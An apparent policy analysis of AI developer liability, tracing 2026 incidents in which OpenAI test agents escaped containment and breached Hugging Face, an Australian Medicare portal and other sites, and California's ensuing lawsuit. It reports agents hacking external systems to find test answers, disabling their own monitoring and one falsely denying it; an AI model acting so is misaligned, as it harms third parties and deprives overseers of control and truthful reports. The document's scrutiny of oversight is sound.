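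Trout responds that regulators also struggle to estimate these risks, and that even crude prices would help. If premiums rose with a company's size or the number of people using its models, developers would have a reason to expand more slowly. But a developer that skipped a safety test would pay the same premium as one that ran it. The insurer could require the test as a condition of cover, but would then have to decide which tests were good enough and check the results, which regulators and auditors already struggle to do.

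A mutual for frontier developers would have very few members, so it could not spread a huge loss widely. Its members might be lenient with one another, although each would have some reason to be strict because a disaster at one company could turn the public against them all. Compulsory cover would need an upper limit. If the limit were $50 billion, a $1 trillion catastrophe would leave 95 per cent of the loss uninsured.

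## OpenAI's agent incidents and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Four months later, California sued OpenAI. No customer was using the models, so no deploying firm was involved and OpenAI had no contract through which to pass on the cost. This makes it easier to see what led OpenAI to answer for its agents' conduct.

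### How the attack came to light

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The agents escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so it did not require one for this model, and the public learned about it because of the attack.

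Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI says that one of its security alerts went off on 19 July and that its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. On either account, Hugging Face had already detected the attack and told the public. Hugging Face used AI tools to spot the intrusion and to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events, so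 it was faster than many victims would have been.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, almost eight weeks before the alert, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the security team closed some of the gaps the agents had used. Testing then resumed because the people handling the outage did not understand how significant the agents' actions were.

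Before the attack, OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It had improved that system with hindsight, so this does not show that the earlier software would have caught the attack in time. In a negligence case, a victim could argue that due care required OpenAI to run its existing monitors on these tests, but would also have to show that those monitors would have caught the attack in time.

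### What OpenAI disclosed next

On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had used a few accounts on other companies' services. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents, both during tests by outside evaluators. One happened during AISI's July test. In the other, the evaluator Irregular had accidentally left its test environment connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

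OpenAI learned of these two incidents from the evaluators, Irregular on 29 July and AISI on 3 August. AISI was publishing its own account, so OpenAI could hardly have kept that incident secret.

OpenAI published a detailed technical report on 26 August, after outside advisers helped check its findings. METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. OpenAI also described a new rule requiring staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule sets no deadline for telling the people an agent has attacked.

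By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). That month it also reported that agents working inside the company had disabled its monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

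The monitoring cases are closer than the Hugging Face attack to what SB 53 requires developers to report. A model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception points to a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" persistence, although it had no satisfying explanation. Any report to the state would be confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI made one.

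### Why Australia heard so late

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

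What prompted the notice is unclear, but OpenAI may have discovered the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack. If so, the delay could include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell Australia. A reporting deadline that runs from when a developer discovers an incident would shorten only the second period. Developers would have to monitor their tests to shorten the first.

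SB 53 would have done little to help Australia in either case, because the breach appears to fall below the law's reporting threshold and incident reports do not go to victims.

### California's investigation

California's investigation produced information that OpenAI's public statements had not. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, which Attorney General Rob Bonta served on 30 September as part of a formal investigation of OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of state attorneys general who also wanted answers from the company about the attack.

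According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that California alleges the company had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents.

The number does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. An agent can escape its test environment without breaking into anything, and one published case might cover several escapes. But outsiders cannot judge how serious the incidents were unless they are disclosed.

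California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena.

### What California alleges

California filed the suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models without enough containment or monitoring, even though it knew they were dangerous, and misled the public by claiming to have strong safeguards. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

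Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Some of the underlying facts are undisputed because OpenAI published them, acknowledging the missed signs and the missing monitoring, but this does not establish that it broke the law.

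### The unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite its name, it does not require the state to show that OpenAI harmed a competitor. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the state can try to show that OpenAI's promises about safe testing were misleading even if it finds no customer who lost money.

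The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total could depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a related one for large numbers of misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants.

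### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. A factory that fills a town with smoke is a traditional example. The state can ask a court to order abatement, meaning an end to the nuisance, before everyone exposed to it has been harmed.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) explains that Bonta applies this idea to OpenAI's development of advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he says could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. California argues in its complaint that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. In economic terms, the state is asking the court to deal with an externality.

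Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond smoke and noise. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint they had promoted for use inside homes. They later agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

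California's claim against OpenAI is more conventional in that it concerns something OpenAI did on its own computers that affected other people, rather than a product that customers misused. California may find it harder to show that a series of attacks on particular organisations threatens the public as a whole. OpenAI could also argue that it has already fixed the weaknesses, which is one reason the undisclosed incidents matter.

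Besides penalties, California wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. An injunction could change how OpenAI runs its tests, but none of these remedies would automatically compensate Hugging Face, which would generally need to bring its own claim. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in July that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

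### Does the suit rely on SB 53?

The complaint's opening page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The suit might still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. News accounts of the suit describe no such claim.

SB 53, California's first frontier AI law, was not the obvious basis for the state's first lawsuit over a frontier model's escape. This may be partly because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly, which excluded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may also fall outside SB 53, because the company wrote a separate framework for that law. The Unfair Competition Law avoids this problem because it can cover a misleading promise in any document.

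The remedies may also have influenced California's choice of laws. SB 53 provides for capped fines, while the older laws let the state seek changes to OpenAI's practices and some of its profits. The suit is evidence that AI developers were already subject to the law before SB 53, and that SB 53 left a gap. General laws can fill that gap only after the state learns of the conduct, and they did not require OpenAI to report its agents' escapes.

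### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misaligned agents. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

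The first point has some support. Anthropic's models also broke into real companies' systems during tests, and METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, as Johnson reports. But a misleading promise is not excused because other developers have the same problem, and their having it could strengthen the case for a court order that they would notice.

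The suit could reduce what the public learns from developers. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its mistakes, which the state can now use as evidence, and other developers might respond by writing vaguer reports. California can limit that risk by concentrating on what OpenAI withheld and on promises it broke. Exempting anything a company admits would go too far, because a developer could then escape responsibility by disclosing its mistakes.

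### The evaluators announced on the same day

On 16 November, the day of the suit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The plan predated the lawsuit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, traces it to a pledge by chief executive Sam Altman on 12 September, which followed a similar one from Anthropic.

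*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that it and five other companies signed on 29 September. The commitments focus on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The suit therefore did not cause OpenAI to create the programme. The investigation might have sped it up, since OpenAI had received a subpoena and could have expected a lawsuit. But Altman also spoke about the value of outside opinions at a conference that Monday, which would explain the date equally well. No public evidence shows that OpenAI chose the date because of the suit.

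Apollo's part is the best documented. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are only unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

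Apollo faces tighter restrictions on publishing what employees tell it. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, it can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee could therefore alert Apollo to a problem that it cannot describe publicly, though Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Critics say the arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied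 that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

The four organisations will do different work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. The announced work covers how models behave and whether OpenAI can catch misbehaviour. It is not designed to determine whether OpenAI told the state and the victims about past incidents.

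### What brought about each step

| Date in 2026 | Step | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The victim's own detection |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility | OpenAI's internal investigation, after the victim's disclosure |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses two incidents in outside tests | Notice from the evaluators |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The company's choice, under public scrutiny |
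| September | Australia hears about the Medicare breach | Not publicly explained |
| 30 September | California serves its subpoena | The state's investigation |
| Before 16 November | OpenAI tells the state about more than 80 losses of control | The state's investigation |
| 16 November | California sues | The investigation, including OpenAI's alleged failure to cooperate |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces four evaluators | Earlier voluntary promises |

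None of OpenAI's disclosures is publicly known to have resulted from SB 53's reporting duty. Journalists added pressure but do not appear to have been the first to uncover any of these incidents. The most important legal duty was to answer a subpoena, and that duty arose only because the state already knew of one attack.

By late August, long before the suit, OpenAI had tightened its test environments, extended its monitoring and delayed some training at what it called significant cost. No government had imposed a penalty by then, so the attack and the publicity around it more likely prompted these changes. OpenAI may also have feared future penalties, or wanted to keep its agents from attacking its own systems again, as they had in July.

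A single case cannot show how often incidents stay hidden. This one became public because the agents attacked a company that was able to detect them and willing to publish what it found. A quieter breach of a less capable victim might never have led to an investigation. The case also has not yet shown whether courts will hold a developer financially liable for dangerous testing.

The suit could reveal more even if California loses, because the state can now ask a court to make OpenAI hand over evidence. Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' files this way. An early settlement could keep OpenAI's records private unless the state insists on publishing them.
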